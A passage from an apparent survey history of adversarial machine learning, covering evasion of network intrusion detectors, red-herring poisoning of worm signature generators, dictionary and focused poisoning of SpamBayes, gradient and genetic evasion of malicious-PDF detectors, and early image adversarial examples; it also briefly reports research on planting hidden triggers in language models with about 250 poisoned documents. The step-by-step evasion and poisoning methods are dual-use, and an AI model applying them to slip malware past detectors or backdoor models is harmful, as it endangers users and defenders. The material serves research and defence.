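δ = maxₓ f̂(x) / f(x) and final length = δ × encoded length

Suppose that "e" makes up 20% of a 300-byte attack but 10% of normal traffic, and that no other byte is more overused. Then δ is 2, and the packet has to grow to 600 bytes, with no "e" in the padding. (In practice the attacker must also allow for the code that decodes the worm, which has to travel unencoded.)

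Fogla and colleagues trained PAYL on two weeks of web traffic to their department at Georgia Tech and gave the attacker one more day of traffic. PAYL caught every copy of the attack produced by CLET, the best disguising tool then available. The blending attacker's profile of single bytes stabilized after 8 to 14 packets. Even when PAYL was set to flag 10% of normal packets, the attacker could evade it with five packets of 730 bytes. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a single packet of 1,460 bytes was enough.

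A more detailed version of PAYL, which counted pairs of bytes, did only slightly better. Finding a substitution that produces only normal pairs is NP-complete, but an approximation was enough for the attacker because this version needed much higher thresholds to avoid false alarms. Fogla and colleagues suggested that the detector instead count pairs of bytes separated by a secret, randomly chosen gap, which the attacker would have to guess. Like the personal vocabulary on which Graham relied for his spam filter, the gap protects only as long as the attacker cannot discover it. Fogla and colleagues had only preliminary results for this method.

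### False clues for signature generators

Mimicry and blending leave the detector's training alone. However, a detector that learns from captured attacks depends on samples that the attacker wrote.

Worms made such learning attractive because they can spread faster than people can analyse them. Analysts traditionally wrote a signature for each worm, a pattern of bytes that a filter uses to recognise it. From about 2003, several groups built programs to write signatures automatically. Newsome, Karp and Song extended this to polymorphic worms in *Polygraph* (2005). They saw that a worm can vary most of its bytes but must keep certain strings, because the bug it exploits requires them.

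Polygraph starts from two pools of captured traffic. An initial detector, too slow or too crude for general use, puts apparent worms into a suspicious pool and everything else into an innocuous one. Polygraph's simplest learner then collects every string that occurs in all the suspicious samples, and its signature blocks any traffic containing all of those strings.

A year later, Newsome, Karp and Song attacked their own system in *Paragraph* (2006). They added "red herrings" to the worm, strings whose only purpose is to get into the signature. In one variant, the first copies of the worm all contain the same 400 red herrings, so the signature requires all 400. The worm then leaves one out and no longer matches. Once the learner has caught a new copy and corrected the signature, the worm leaves out another. The signature misses every new copy until the learner has collected 400 samples. Better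 labelling would not help, because the initial detector has labelled all of these samples correctly as worms.

The other variant does not require the worm to find out when a new signature appears. Each copy includes each of α red herrings with probability p. After s samples, about αpˢ of them will have turned up in every sample by chance and so entered the signature. The next copy contains all of these with probability p raised to that number, so the signature misses a share

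F(s) = 1 − p^(αpˢ)

of new copies. With 400 red herrings and p = 0.995, about 242 are still in the signature after 100 samples, and it misses 70% of the worms. Newsome and colleagues confirmed the formula using a real attack on a web server. They hid the red herrings in 800 bytes of padding that the attack needed anyway.

They then estimated the damage with a model of a worm spreading among a million vulnerable machines while a learner watched 1,000 network addresses. They assumed that without red herrings, five samples would give a correct signature, in which case the worm would infect 4,990 machines, or 0.5%. Dropping red herrings one at a time raised this to 330,000, and the random variant raised it to 305,000. The model favours the defender by assuming that every new signature reaches every filter instantly and that the worm picks its targets at random.

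Polygraph's naive Bayes learner resisted red herrings. It set its threshold using innocuous traffic, so extra suspicious strings only made the worm easier to catch. Newsome and colleagues therefore chose strings that occur together in a small share of legitimate requests, perhaps 5%, and put only some of them into each copy of the worm. The learner counted these strings as evidence of a worm, and the legitimate requests that contained all of them scored higher than the worm did. Any threshold then either blocked those requests or let the worm through, however many samples the learner collected. Polygraph used old traffic for its innocuous pool to keep worm samples out, but an attacker could plant the chosen strings there in advance, even before finding a bug to exploit.

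Hamsa, a rival generator that stops adding strings once its signature causes few enough false alarms, missed only 5% of worms under the conditions in which Polygraph missed 70%. Newsome and colleagues considered systems that run the vulnerable program and observe which bytes trigger the bug more promising, because red herrings don't trigger it. Such systems are harder to deploy than a network monitor. A later conference talk, *Limits of Learning-based Signature*, presented lower bounds on how quickly any generator that extracts patterns, not just Polygraph, can find the right signature when an adversary interferes.

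### Making a spam filter block good mail

*Paragraph* had suggested that similar attacks would work on spam filters. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried this in 2008 on SpamBayes, the filter that Wittel and Wu had evaded by adding common words. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on incoming mail, and that the attacker controls the body of some of those messages but not the headers. They also assumed that the attack messages are always labelled as spam in the training data, which is a modest assumption because the messages are spam and a careful user would label them that way.

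The attacker wants the filter to block legitimate mail, rather than let spam through as in the usual attack. If it blocks enough legitimate mail, the victim turns the filter off and sees all the spam.

Retraining raises the spam score of every word in an attack message, as with "campus" in the toy filter. Each word's score is independent of the others, and raising it never makes a message containing that word look more innocent. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail therefore does best to include as many words as possible. Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words on Usenet, a system of internet discussion groups. The Usenet list included slang and common misspellings. With control of 1% of a 10,000-message training set, an attacker using this list could make the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.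 The researchers judged that most users would then gain nothing from the filter.

The attack was larger than the figure of 1% implies, because the messages were very long. At 2% of the training set, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the ordinary mail combined.

A more discreet version, the focused attack, targets one expected e-mail. A company bidding for a contract might send the customer spam full of its competitor's name, products and staff, so that the filter blocks the competitor's bid. A well-informed attacker could keep the chosen message out of the inbox 90% of the time, while attackers who knew less had weaker results. With 300 attack messages added to a mailbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the target's words changed the filter's verdict on 60% of targets. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified 32%. Each percentage is based on only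 twenty target e-mails.

Nelson and colleagues tested two defences. The first, Reject On Negative Impact, measures each new message's effect on the filter before accepting it for training. It trains a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the candidate, and compares the errors on 50 others, repeating this with five random samples. Each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between the two figures caught every dictionary message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spams in the test. But the method could not detect focused attacks, because they target an e-mail that has not arrived yet and so cannot be among the 50.

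The second defence adjusts the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so their order might stay the same. Nelson and colleagues set new thresholds using half of the training data. The filter then stopped labelling legitimate mail as spam, although it still marked some of it "unsure". It also marked almost all spam "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the messages, so users would still have to sort the spam by hand.

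### Three ways to classify an attack

The Berkeley group had already published a scheme for comparing such attacks. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), presented a taxonomy, which Nelson and colleagues set out along three axes:

- Influence: a causative attack changes the training data, and an exploratory attack only sends inputs to a finished classifier.
- Security violation: an integrity attack gets harmful inputs through, and an availability attack makes the classifier block harmless ones.
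- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one particular input or type of input, and an indiscriminate attack a broad class.

Evasion, in these terms, is an exploratory attack on integrity, and poisoning is any causative attack. The attacks described so far fit as follows.

| Attack | Influence | Violation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the cheapest disguise for one spam | Exploratory | Integrity | Targeted |
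| Lists of good words for any spam | Exploratory | Integrity | Indiscriminate |
| Mimicry and blending | Exploratory | Integrity | Targeted |
| Red herrings in worms | Causative | Integrity | Targeted |
| Worm strings borrowed from legitimate requests | Causative | Availability | Targeted |
| Dictionary attack on SpamBayes | Causative | Availability | Indiscriminate |
| Focused attack on SpamBayes | Causative | Availability | Targeted |

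Some placements are debatable. Nelson and colleagues count the borrowed strings as an attack on availability, but a defender who refuses to block legitimate requests will miss the worm instead, which is a failure of integrity. The specificity axis helps in judging defences. Reject On Negative Impact, for example, measures average damage, so it suits indiscriminate attacks and can miss targeted ones.

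### One training point against a support vector machine

The dictionary attack needed no calculation because SpamBayes scores every word separately. A support vector machine, the wide-margin classifier that Globerson and Roweis had tried to harden, fits all its weights together, so the effect of adding one training example is much harder to predict. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov worked out how to compute this effect in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012).

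Their attacker knows the learning method and the training data. He may add one point, x_c, with a label of his choice, and wants the retrained classifier to make as many errors as possible. To measure his success he collects a separate validation set of examples xₖ with labels yₖ (+1 or −1) and tries to maximise

L(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ))

where f is the score that the classifier gives after training with x_c included. The loss L grows as examples end up on the wrong side of the boundary, or too close to it.

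The attacker begins by copying an example from one class and giving it the label of the other. He then repeats three steps:

1. Retrain the classifier with the false example included.
2. Compute the gradient of L for small movements of x_c.
3. Move x_c a small distance along the gradient, so that the loss increases.

The attacker stops when the loss no longer grows noticeably. The second step is the difficult one, because moving x_c also moves the boundary. However, the boundary depends only on the support vectors, the training examples that lie on the edge of the margin or on the wrong side of that edge. As long as a small move does not change which examples are support vectors, the boundary shifts smoothly and the attacker can calculate by how much. This is why he takes small steps. The procedure may end at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

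Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained classifiers to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8 and 4 from 0, using 100 training images for each. In the runs they show, adding a single altered image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Mislabelling a random image did much less harm, so the extra error came from altering the image. The altered images came to look more like the digit on their false label. For example, the foot of a 7 labelled as a 1 became straighter.

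One image in about a hundred is again roughly 1% of the training data, and with so few examples, each has an unusually large influence. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that their results varied a good deal between runs for this reason. They also say it is unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the exact training data, though an attacker could collect similar data instead. The mathematics also covers curved boundaries, but they tested those only on artificial two-dimensional data.

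According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), the systems most exposed to poisoning are those that keep retraining on data collected in use, especially when nobody checks the labels. Much of the concern has since shifted to large language models, which learn from text that anyone can publish on the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden trigger in models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models had learned from far more text.

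## Malicious PDF detectors, 2013–2016

Besides text and pictures, a PDF file can contain forms, Flash animations and JavaScript code, which can run as soon as somebody opens the file. The format's documentation is over 7,000 pages long, according to the talk in which Šrndić and Laskov (2013) presented *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*.

Programs that support all of this contain many bugs. A typical malicious PDF exploits one of them, most often in Adobe's reader, to take control of the computer and download more malware. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, counted 128 newly reported vulnerabilities in Adobe's Acrobat readers between January and early December 2015, almost three times as many as in all of 2014. They also note that people open PDFs more readily than other files. By 2017 macros in Microsoft Office documents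 had also become a major carrier of malware, according to *Digital Investigation of PDF Files* (2017), but PDFs remained a serious threat.

### What the detectors measured

Static analysis may not find a malicious script in a PDF, because an attacker can scatter pieces of the script through the document and assemble them only when the file opens. To detect malicious PDFs, Šrndić and Laskov, of the University of Tübingen, therefore ignored the scripts and measured how the file was organised.

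A PDF consists of objects that contain or point to other objects, roughly in a tree. One path might lead from the root to the list of pages, and from there to the number of pages. Šrndić and Laskov called these routes structural paths. Their files contained over 9 million different paths, and they kept the 6,087 that occurred in at least 1,000 files. As with the words in the toy spam filter, each feature was 1 if the path occurred in the file and 0 if not. Paths to scripts that run on opening were typical of malware. Harmless files typically had paths to metadata (details such as the title and author), which malware writers tend to omit to keep their files small.

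In the laboratory, the resulting classifier missed 44 of 38,207 malicious files and raised 10 false alarms on about 90,000 harmless ones. It did worse in a ten-week trial with weekly retraining, detecting 87% of the malware against 93% for the best antivirus program in the comparison, although it beat that program in seven of the ten weeks. In one week it missed 37% of the malware. That week's files included 1,842 that had different bytes but exactly the same structure, so they all occupied a single point in the feature space, just on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary.

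### The claim that a curved boundary resists attack

The classifier was a support vector machine with a curved boundary. It compares a new file x with its support vectors x₁, x₂, … (the training examples that determine the boundary) and computes the score

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

Here yᵢ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a harmless one, αᵢ is the weight that the example received in training, and b is a constant. A positive score means malware. The function k, called the kernel, measures how similar two files are. Šrndić and Laskov used the radial kernel,

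k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

which equals 1 when two files have identical features and falls towards 0 as they grow apart, faster for a larger γ. A file therefore scores high if it lies close to malicious examples and far from harmless ones.

Šrndić and Laskov then tried to evade their own detector. They assumed that the attacker knows the classifier completely but can only add paths to a malicious file, because removing parts might stop the malware from working. Adding one feature defeated a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single features. Evading a linear support vector machine took moderate effort. The attacker added the features whose weights counted most toward a benign classification, just as spammers had added good words. The same strategy failed against the radial kernel.

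Šrndić and Laskov then tried what they called the strongest conceivable mimicry attack. They took the harmless file furthest from the decision boundary and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious files. This cut the detection rate of a linear support vector machine to about 50%. With the radial kernel, the number of missed files rose from 28 to 30. They reported a success rate of 0.025%, though two extra misses in 5,000 come to 0.04%.

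They admitted that they had no rigorous explanation for this. They guessed that a curved classifier in effect computes its own features from the file's paths, using a complicated transformation that is hard to reverse. They also suggested that classifiers that are easier to interpret are easier to evade, since the decision tree was the easiest to do both to and the radial kernel was the hardest.

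A weakness of this guess is that an attacker who knows the score function doesn't need to reverse the transformation. The attacker only needs to find a small change that lowers the score, make it, and repeat the process.

### Following the gradient

Later in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, turned this idea into a general attack. Šrndić and Laskov were among the authors. They wrote the attacker's task as

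minimise g(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

where x is the original malicious file, x′ the altered one, and d the distance between them, which stands for the attacker's effort. In theory the attacker could stop as soon as the score turns negative. Biggio and colleagues had him push it as low as he could, because a designer can easily defeat a narrow escape by shifting the threshold a little.

*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, credits this work with the first optimisation-based evasion of learning algorithms, before the similar discovery in image networks. The credit is a little generous, since Dalvi and colleagues had already computed the smallest changes needed to disguise a spam message in 2004. But their method worked only for a linear filter, while the new attack worked for any classifier with a smooth score.

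To follow the gradient, the attacker has to compute it. For the radial kernel, begin with a single support vector xᵢ. The exponent −γ‖x′ − xᵢ‖² has the gradient −2γ(x′ − xᵢ), and by the chain rule the gradient of the whole exponential is that vector times the exponential itself:

∇k(x′, xᵢ) = −2γ k(x′, xᵢ)(x′ − xᵢ)

The score is a weighted sum of such kernels plus a constant, which has no gradient, so

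∇g(x′) = −2γ Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x′, xᵢ)(x′ − xᵢ)

The attacker wants the score to fall, so he moves in the opposite direction. Each malicious support vector pushes the file away and each harmless one pulls it closer, though very distant ones have almost no influence. Anyone who knows the classifier can compute the formula without reversing a transformation.

The attack repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current x′.
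2. Move x′ a small distance against it.
3. If x′ is now further than d_max from the original, bring it back to the limit.
4. Stop when the score no longer falls noticeably.

When features are whole numbers, such as counts, the attacker picks the permitted change that best matches the computed direction. The procedure closely resembles the 2012 poisoning attack, in which the attacker moved a training example to increase the classifier's errors. Evasion takes much less computation because the attacker doesn't have to retrain the classifier after each step.

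### The pull towards legitimate files

Following the slope of the score downhill can lead an attacker to the wrong place. Suppose that a classifier has a single feature and two support vectors, a malicious one at 2 and a harmless one at 10, each with a weight of 1, and that γ = 0.05 and b = 0.1. A file at 2 scores about +1.06, and one at 10 scores about −0.86. Halfway between them, at 6, the slope is −0.36, so the attacker has a clear direction. At 30, both kernel values are practically zero. The score there is +0.1, which means malware, and the slope is also practically zero, so the attacker can't tell from it which way to change the file.

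Real feature spaces consist mostly of regions without training examples, because a few hundred files cannot fill thousands of dimensions. Training hardly constrains the score in these regions, so it may be flat or have a dip whose lowest point is still positive. An attacker who uses a surrogate faces another risk, because the surrogate and the target may disagree most where neither had training data.

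Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term to the quantity that the attacker minimises:

F(x′) = g(x′) − (λ/n) Σᵢ exp(−d(x′, xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n known legitimate files xᵢ and estimates how densely such files are packed around x′. Because of the minus sign, F falls as that density rises. The number h sets how far each file's influence reaches, and λ sets how much the whole term counts. In the example, with h = 10, the legitimate file at 10 contributes exp(−2), or about 0.14, at the point 30, while its kernel there is only 0.000000002. This contribution is enough to draw the attacker back to where the legitimate files are.

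They called this the mimicry term, after the attacks on intrusion detectors that imitate normal traffic. An attack that uses it usually requires more changes, because it no longer takes the most direct route to a low score.

Biggio and colleagues illustrated the effect with MNIST digits, training a linear support vector machine on 100 images to tell 3 from 7. They let the attack change a 3 by a total of 5,000 grey levels, about as much as turning 20 of its 784 pixels from black to white. With λ = 0, the classifier soon labelled the image a 7, although it only weakly resembled one. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

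### Adding keywords to PDFs

For PDFs they used the features of a detector by Maiorca, Giacinto and Corona, which counts how often each of about 100 keywords occurs in a file. The keywords show what kinds of object the file contains. Removing an object risks corrupting the file, but the format makes it easy to add new ones. They therefore added the condition that no count may fall (x ≤ x′ for every feature). The distance d was the number of keywords added.

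Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious PDFs from Contagio, a public malware collection, and 500 harmless ones from the web. They trained on half the files, tested on the other half, and averaged the results over five random splits. They set every classifier to a false positive rate of 0.5% and let the attacker add up to 50 keywords to a file. One attacker had full knowledge of the classifier. Another knew only its features and type, and trained a surrogate on 100 files that he had labelled by querying the target.

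They plotted the evasion rates as curves and described them in words, which come to the following for the attacker with full knowledge.

| Target | Gradient alone | With the mimicry term |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | Almost always evaded after 5 to 10 added keywords | Evaded less often |
| Support vector machine with radial kernel | Evaded, but harder than the linear one | Evaded much more often at one setting of γ |
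| Neural network | Much more resistant | Evaded much more often |

The attacker with limited knowledge did only slightly worse when he used the gradient alone, even though his surrogate was trained on a fifth as many files as the target.

The linear classifier's gradient is the same everywhere, so the attacker adds one keyword until its count reaches 100, the maximum the experiment allowed, then moves to the next. The plain attack made the neural network look much safer than it was, because the network's score was so flat far from the boundary that for many files the attack never got started. Adding the mimicry term gave the attack a direction to follow.

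The radial kernel offered some protection, but far less than the figure of two files in 5,000 had suggested, so nonlinearity alone could not explain so low a figure. The experiment used a different and much smaller set of features than Šrndić and Laskov's detector, so it did not settle whether that detector was safe. Biggio and colleagues also altered only the lists of features. They considered it straightforward to produce matching PDFs but did not check whether such files would still do harm.

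As a defence, they proposed classifiers that draw the boundary tightly around the known legitimate files and treat the empty regions outside it as malicious. An attacker would then have to make the malicious file resemble a legitimate one, which might be impossible without breaking the exploit. They expected this defence to cause more false alarms.

### PDFrate, a detector on the web

The next target was PDFrate, a detector in actual use. Anyone could upload a PDF to its website and receive a score. Smutz and Stavrou had described it in *Malicious PDF Detection Using Metadata and Structural Features* (2012) and reported accuracy well above 99% on a collection of more than 100,000 files. PDFrate is a random forest, a set of 1,000 decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the training data. The score is the share of trees that vote "malicious". The trees use 202 features,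 such as the number of fonts, the length of the author's name and the positions of certain objects in the file. Smutz and Stavrou had published descriptions of 135 of them.

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov examined how much an attacker would need to know to evade the PDFrate detector. They reimplemented its 135 documented features and found a way to change the values of 68, though they could only increase 33 of those. Their method worked because PDFrate searched a file's raw bytes for patterns without properly interpreting the file, so it also counted added material that PDF readers skip.

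Turning a computed x′ into a real file was still awkward, partly because changing one feature could change others as a side effect. Any addition changed the file's size and the relative position of everything in it, and several features measured positions. The computed values could also be impossible. In one example, the author's name had a length of zero but contained eleven characters of various kinds, and sometimes the file size was negative. Šrndić and Laskov computed all the desired values first, then applied as many as they could and hoped the result would be close enough.

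All their attackers knew the documented features. Beyond that, an attacker might also know the training data, the type of classifier, both or neither. Without the training data, he collected about 10,000 PDFs of his own. Šrndić and Laskov tried two attacks:

- In the mimicry attack, the attacker imitates 30 harmless files in turn and keeps the version that scores lowest on a classifier he has trained himself.
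- In the gradient attack, he uses the method of Biggio and colleagues with the mimicry term. A random forest has no gradient, because its score jumps whenever a tree changes its vote, so he attacks a support vector machine as a surrogate.

Both attacks ran offline, and only the finished files went to PDFrate. The test used 100 malicious files that should have been especially hard to disguise because they came from PDFrate's own training data. Before the attacks, 97 of them scored 100%.

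After the attacks, the median score was between 28% and 42%. When the attacker knew only the features, mimicry lowered the median to 42% and the gradient attack lowered it to about 34%. Knowing the training data as well brought the gradient attack's median down to 29%. Mimicry reached 28% when the attacker also knew the training data and the type of classifier. Every attack except mimicry with knowledge of the features alone would have got at least three quarters of the files past a threshold of 50%.

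Most of the damage came from knowing the features, and the attacker's other knowledge added surprisingly little. The attacker who had to collect his own data had a poor surrogate, which classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly and misclassified more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files as harmless before he had changed them. Following the surrogate's gradient still lowered the files' scores on PDFrate, but the attack transferred only partially. It moved every file far into the surrogate's harmless region, while PDFrate's random forest still gave many of them a substantial share of malicious votes.

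Šrndić and Laskov called this the first automated practical attack on a deployed learning-based classifier that altered real files without knowledge of the learned model. But the attack depended on PDFrate's crude way of reading files, and they conceded that the added material was trivial to detect for anyone who knew what to look for. They used Wepawet, an online analysis service, to confirm that the files were still malicious. Xu and colleagues later objected that Wepawet finds malicious code but does not confirm that it runs in a real PDF reader.

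### Training against the expected attack

Smutz and Stavrou had foreseen attacks on PDFrate and tested one in which a malware author gives the six most important features random values typical of harmless files. They found that this badly damaged the classifier, and that including a small share of such altered examples in the training data restored its accuracy.

Šrndić and Laskov repeated the test and confirmed both results when they altered only the lists of features. The attack was ineffective with real files, because they could modify only five of the ten most important features, and changing several at once disturbed others. The defence had been protecting PDFrate mainly against an attack that worked only on feature lists.

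The same defence left detection accuracy below 10% against their own mimicry attack. When they put examples of the mimicry attack into the training data instead, the classifier resisted it. Lowd and Meek's retraining of the Hotmail filters had left open what happens when the attacker changes his method; here, the protection practically disappeared.

### Malware inside a harmless file

Such training could easily leave out an attack that was already known. The attacks described so far start with a malicious file and make it look harmless. In *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*, Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013) instead started with a harmless file and put malicious content into it, an attack they called reverse mimicry.

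A malicious PDF usually has no fonts, few pages and no metadata. An attacker who wants to disguise one has to add these structural features, whereas an attacker who starts from a harmless document already has them. If the inserted content changes the structure only slightly, the file stays well inside the region that the detector classifies as harmless. Lowd and Meek's procedure for spam had also started from a legitimate message. The PDF attacker needs no gradient, surrogate model or queries, and one file may pass several detectors if they all judge by structure.

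Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto reported that reverse mimicry easily defeated various detectors of this kind. They had designed the keyword detector that supplied the features for the gradient attack. According to Šrndić and Laskov, reverse mimicry also worked against PDFrate in a small-scale experiment. Its main weakness is that someone has to construct the file by hand, and Xu and colleagues say that it works only with simple malicious content.

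### Evolving files that still work

By 2015 nobody had published an evasion of Hidost, as the radial-kernel detector that Šrndić and Laskov had declared almost immune was now known. Xu, Qi and Evans, at the University of Virginia, attacked both Hidost and PDFrate with EvadeML, a system that needed only the score the target gave each file, not a gradient or a surrogate. To avoid flooding PDFrate's public website with queries, they used an open-source copy that Šrndić and Laskov had written.

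EvadeML uses genetic programming, a search method modelled on natural selection. It begins with one malicious PDF, the seed, and proceeds as follows:

1. It makes 48 variants of the seed by random deletions, insertions and replacements of objects. The new objects come from three harmless PDFs.
2. It opens each variant in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with a PDF reader, and records whether the original malicious behaviour still occurs.
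3. It obtains the target's score for each variant.
4. It keeps the most promising variants and alters them again, for up to 20 generations.

A single number, called the fitness, decides which variants are promising. For PDFrate, whose threshold is 0.5, it is

fitness(x) = 0.5 − score(x) if x still behaves maliciously, and the lowest possible value if not

A variant succeeds if its fitness is positive. Variants that have lost their malicious behaviour are useless as parents, since random changes are very unlikely to restore it. EvadeML replaces them with the seed or one of the best earlier variants.

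The sandbox is the most important part of the design. Xu and colleagues only had to check whether a variant still did what its seed had done, not recognise malware in general. All their seeds tried to download further malware. The sandbox simulated the internet and recorded which addresses each file tried to contact, and a variant counted as working if it contacted the same ones as its seed. Earlier researchers had ruled out deleting objects as too risky, but EvadeML could delete objects as well as add them because it could check afterwards whether a deletion had broken anything.

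The check also limited the choice of seeds. Of 10,980 malicious PDFs in the Contagio collection, only 1,414 showed any network activity in the sandbox, which ran an old version of Adobe's reader. Removing duplicates and damaged files left 1,384. PDFrate detected 1,378 of these unmodified files, but Hidost detected only 502, missing 64%. Xu and colleagues used the 500 files that both detectors caught.

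EvadeML found working variants that evaded PDFrate for all 500 seeds, and working variants that evaded Hidost for all 500 as well.

| | PDFrate | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds evaded | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Evasive variants found | 16,985 | 2,859 |
| Average time per seed | 16 minutes | 5 minutes |

EvadeML ran on one ordinary desktop computer and spent most of its time on the sandbox tests. It got faster as it went because it first tried the series of changes that had worked on earlier seeds, which often worked on new ones too.

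For 162 seeds, a single change that brought in a page from a harmless document was enough to evade PDFrate. Inserting several pages lowered one file's score from 0.998 to 0.43. Xu and colleagues changed that file's features one at a time and found that the number of fonts had the largest effect. Malware authors rarely put text in their files, so most malicious PDFs in the training data had no fonts, and the classifier had learned to rely on this. The Windows models that looked for the text "Microsoft Windows" had the same kind of flaw.

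Evading Hidost generally took fewer changes and less time than evading PDFrate. The longest successful series contained 85 changes, compared with 354 for PDFrate. The 85-change series worked on 198 seeds, although it affected only 23 of the 6,087 features. Its changes included adding metadata and removing parts of forms that the malware did not need.

These results contradict the 2013 claim. Of the 2,859 variants that evaded Hidost, 761 added features without removing any, so the detector could be evaded even under Šrndić and Laskov's assumption that an attacker can't remove anything. The strongest attack they could conceive of copied the features of one harmless file, and they showed that it failed. Xu and colleagues warn against concluding that a classifier is safe because particular manual attacks fail.

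The classifiers' features did affect how well evasions transferred. For 388 seeds, the variants that evaded Hidost also evaded PDFrate, which EvadeML had not used in making them. Variants made to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two seeds. Adding pages and fonts changes many of PDFrate's counts but few structural paths, whereas the changes needed to evade Hidost also disrupt PDFrate's counts.

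EvadeML received an exact score for every variant, could submit as many variants as it liked, and faced classifiers that never changed in response. An attacker with his own copy of the detector has all three advantages, but one who relies on an online service may not.

### Hiding the score and choosing better features

The simplest defence would be to withhold the score and tell users only whether a file is malicious. Xu and colleagues thought this might make their search infeasible, because all unsuccessful variants would look equally bad. They doubted it would help much in the long run, given how many of the evasions found against Hidost also worked against PDFrate. An attacker could run the search on a surrogate classifier and send only the results to the real target.

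*Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) introduced *EvadeHC*, a method that lets an attacker evade a classifier without seeing its scores or using a surrogate. It builds its own measure of progress from the limited feedback available and uses that in place of the scores. EvadeHC evaded PDFrate and Hidost for every file in its test set and outperformed earlier methods that could see the scores.

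Lowering PDFrate's threshold gives only limited protection against evasion. It could catch many of the files from the 2014 attacks that scored around 30%, and Smutz and Stavrou had claimed that any threshold between 20% and 80% gave about the same accuracy, because ordinary files score close to 0 or 100%. But when Šrndić and Laskov held the false positive rate below 0.5%, the attacks still dramatically reduced detection. An evolutionary search can also aim for a lower score, since EvadeML stopped at 50% only because that was the threshold.

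Retraining a detector on the variants that attackers submit would give them a way to poison it. Xu and colleagues also expected little from larger training sets, since no collection of existing malware contains the files that will be designed to evade the next classifier. They argued that the features themselves were at fault. The number of fonts or the presence of metadata reflects how malware authors happen to work, not what makes a file dangerous. Removing the features that EvadeML had changed would not solve the problem, because they suspected that nearly all the others were just as superficial.

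Later experiments on four PDF detectors gave some support to this diagnosis. Researchers repeatedly attacked a detector with an automatic method that produced real PDFs, and retrained it on the results. When they used altered lists of features instead of real PDFs, which are much harder to generate, the retrained detector could be considerably less robust against attacks that used real PDFs. The difference nearly vanished once they identified the features a malicious PDF needs to work, called conserved features, and built the defence around those.

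## Image-recognition networks, 2013: a second discovery

While security researchers were disguising PDF files, another group came upon the same weakness with no attacker in mind. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to know what image-recognition networks had learned. These networks had only recently become good enough for the question to be interesting. In 2012 a network now known as AlexNet had won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Before that time, according to Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a talk on the history of the subject, most researchers saw nothing interesting in inputs that fool a classifier, because mistakes were the rule. (Goodfellow was one of the seven authors of the 2013 paper.)

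### What a unit in a network represents

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, applies a fixed nonlinear function to it and passes the result on. The first layer receives the pixels, and the last produces a score for every possible label. PDFrate's designers had chosen its features by hand, but a network learns its own during training, and nobody can tell directly what those features measure.

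The usual way to find out what a unit detected was to collect the images that made its output highest and look for what they had in common. If they all showed white flowers, the unit was presumably a detector of white flowers. Let φ(x) be the list of outputs that a layer produces for an image x. For unit i, this method picks the images with the largest φ(x)·eᵢ, where eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. As a control, Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a list of random numbers, v, which picks images using a random mixture of all the units in the layer. The images with the largest φ(x)·v also seemed to have something in common. They concluded that the meaning lies in the layer as a whole and not in its individual units.

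They judged the images by eye, which is a weak test. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, written in 2014 for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that people are very good at finding themes in random collections, even lists of words. Nobody had checked how much meaning people would find in a random handful of training images.

The second question was how small changes to an image affect a network's answer. Researchers assumed that a network would still label a photograph of a bus "bus" after a very slight alteration. Finding the smallest change that produced a different label could show which features the network relied on to recognise a bus. The changes that Szegedy and colleagues found were almost invisible, although Biggio and Roli report that the team had expected them to affect the background of the picture or the structure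 and appearance of the object.

### Searching for the smallest change

Let x be an image with m pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and let f(x) be the label that the network gives it. Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label l and looked for a change r that would

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary length of r, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The first condition requires the network to give the altered image the chosen label, and the second requires every pixel to stay within the permitted range.

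The first condition is awkward, because a label either changes or doesn't, and while it stays the same it gives no hint of which way to go. They therefore replaced the condition with a penalty:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

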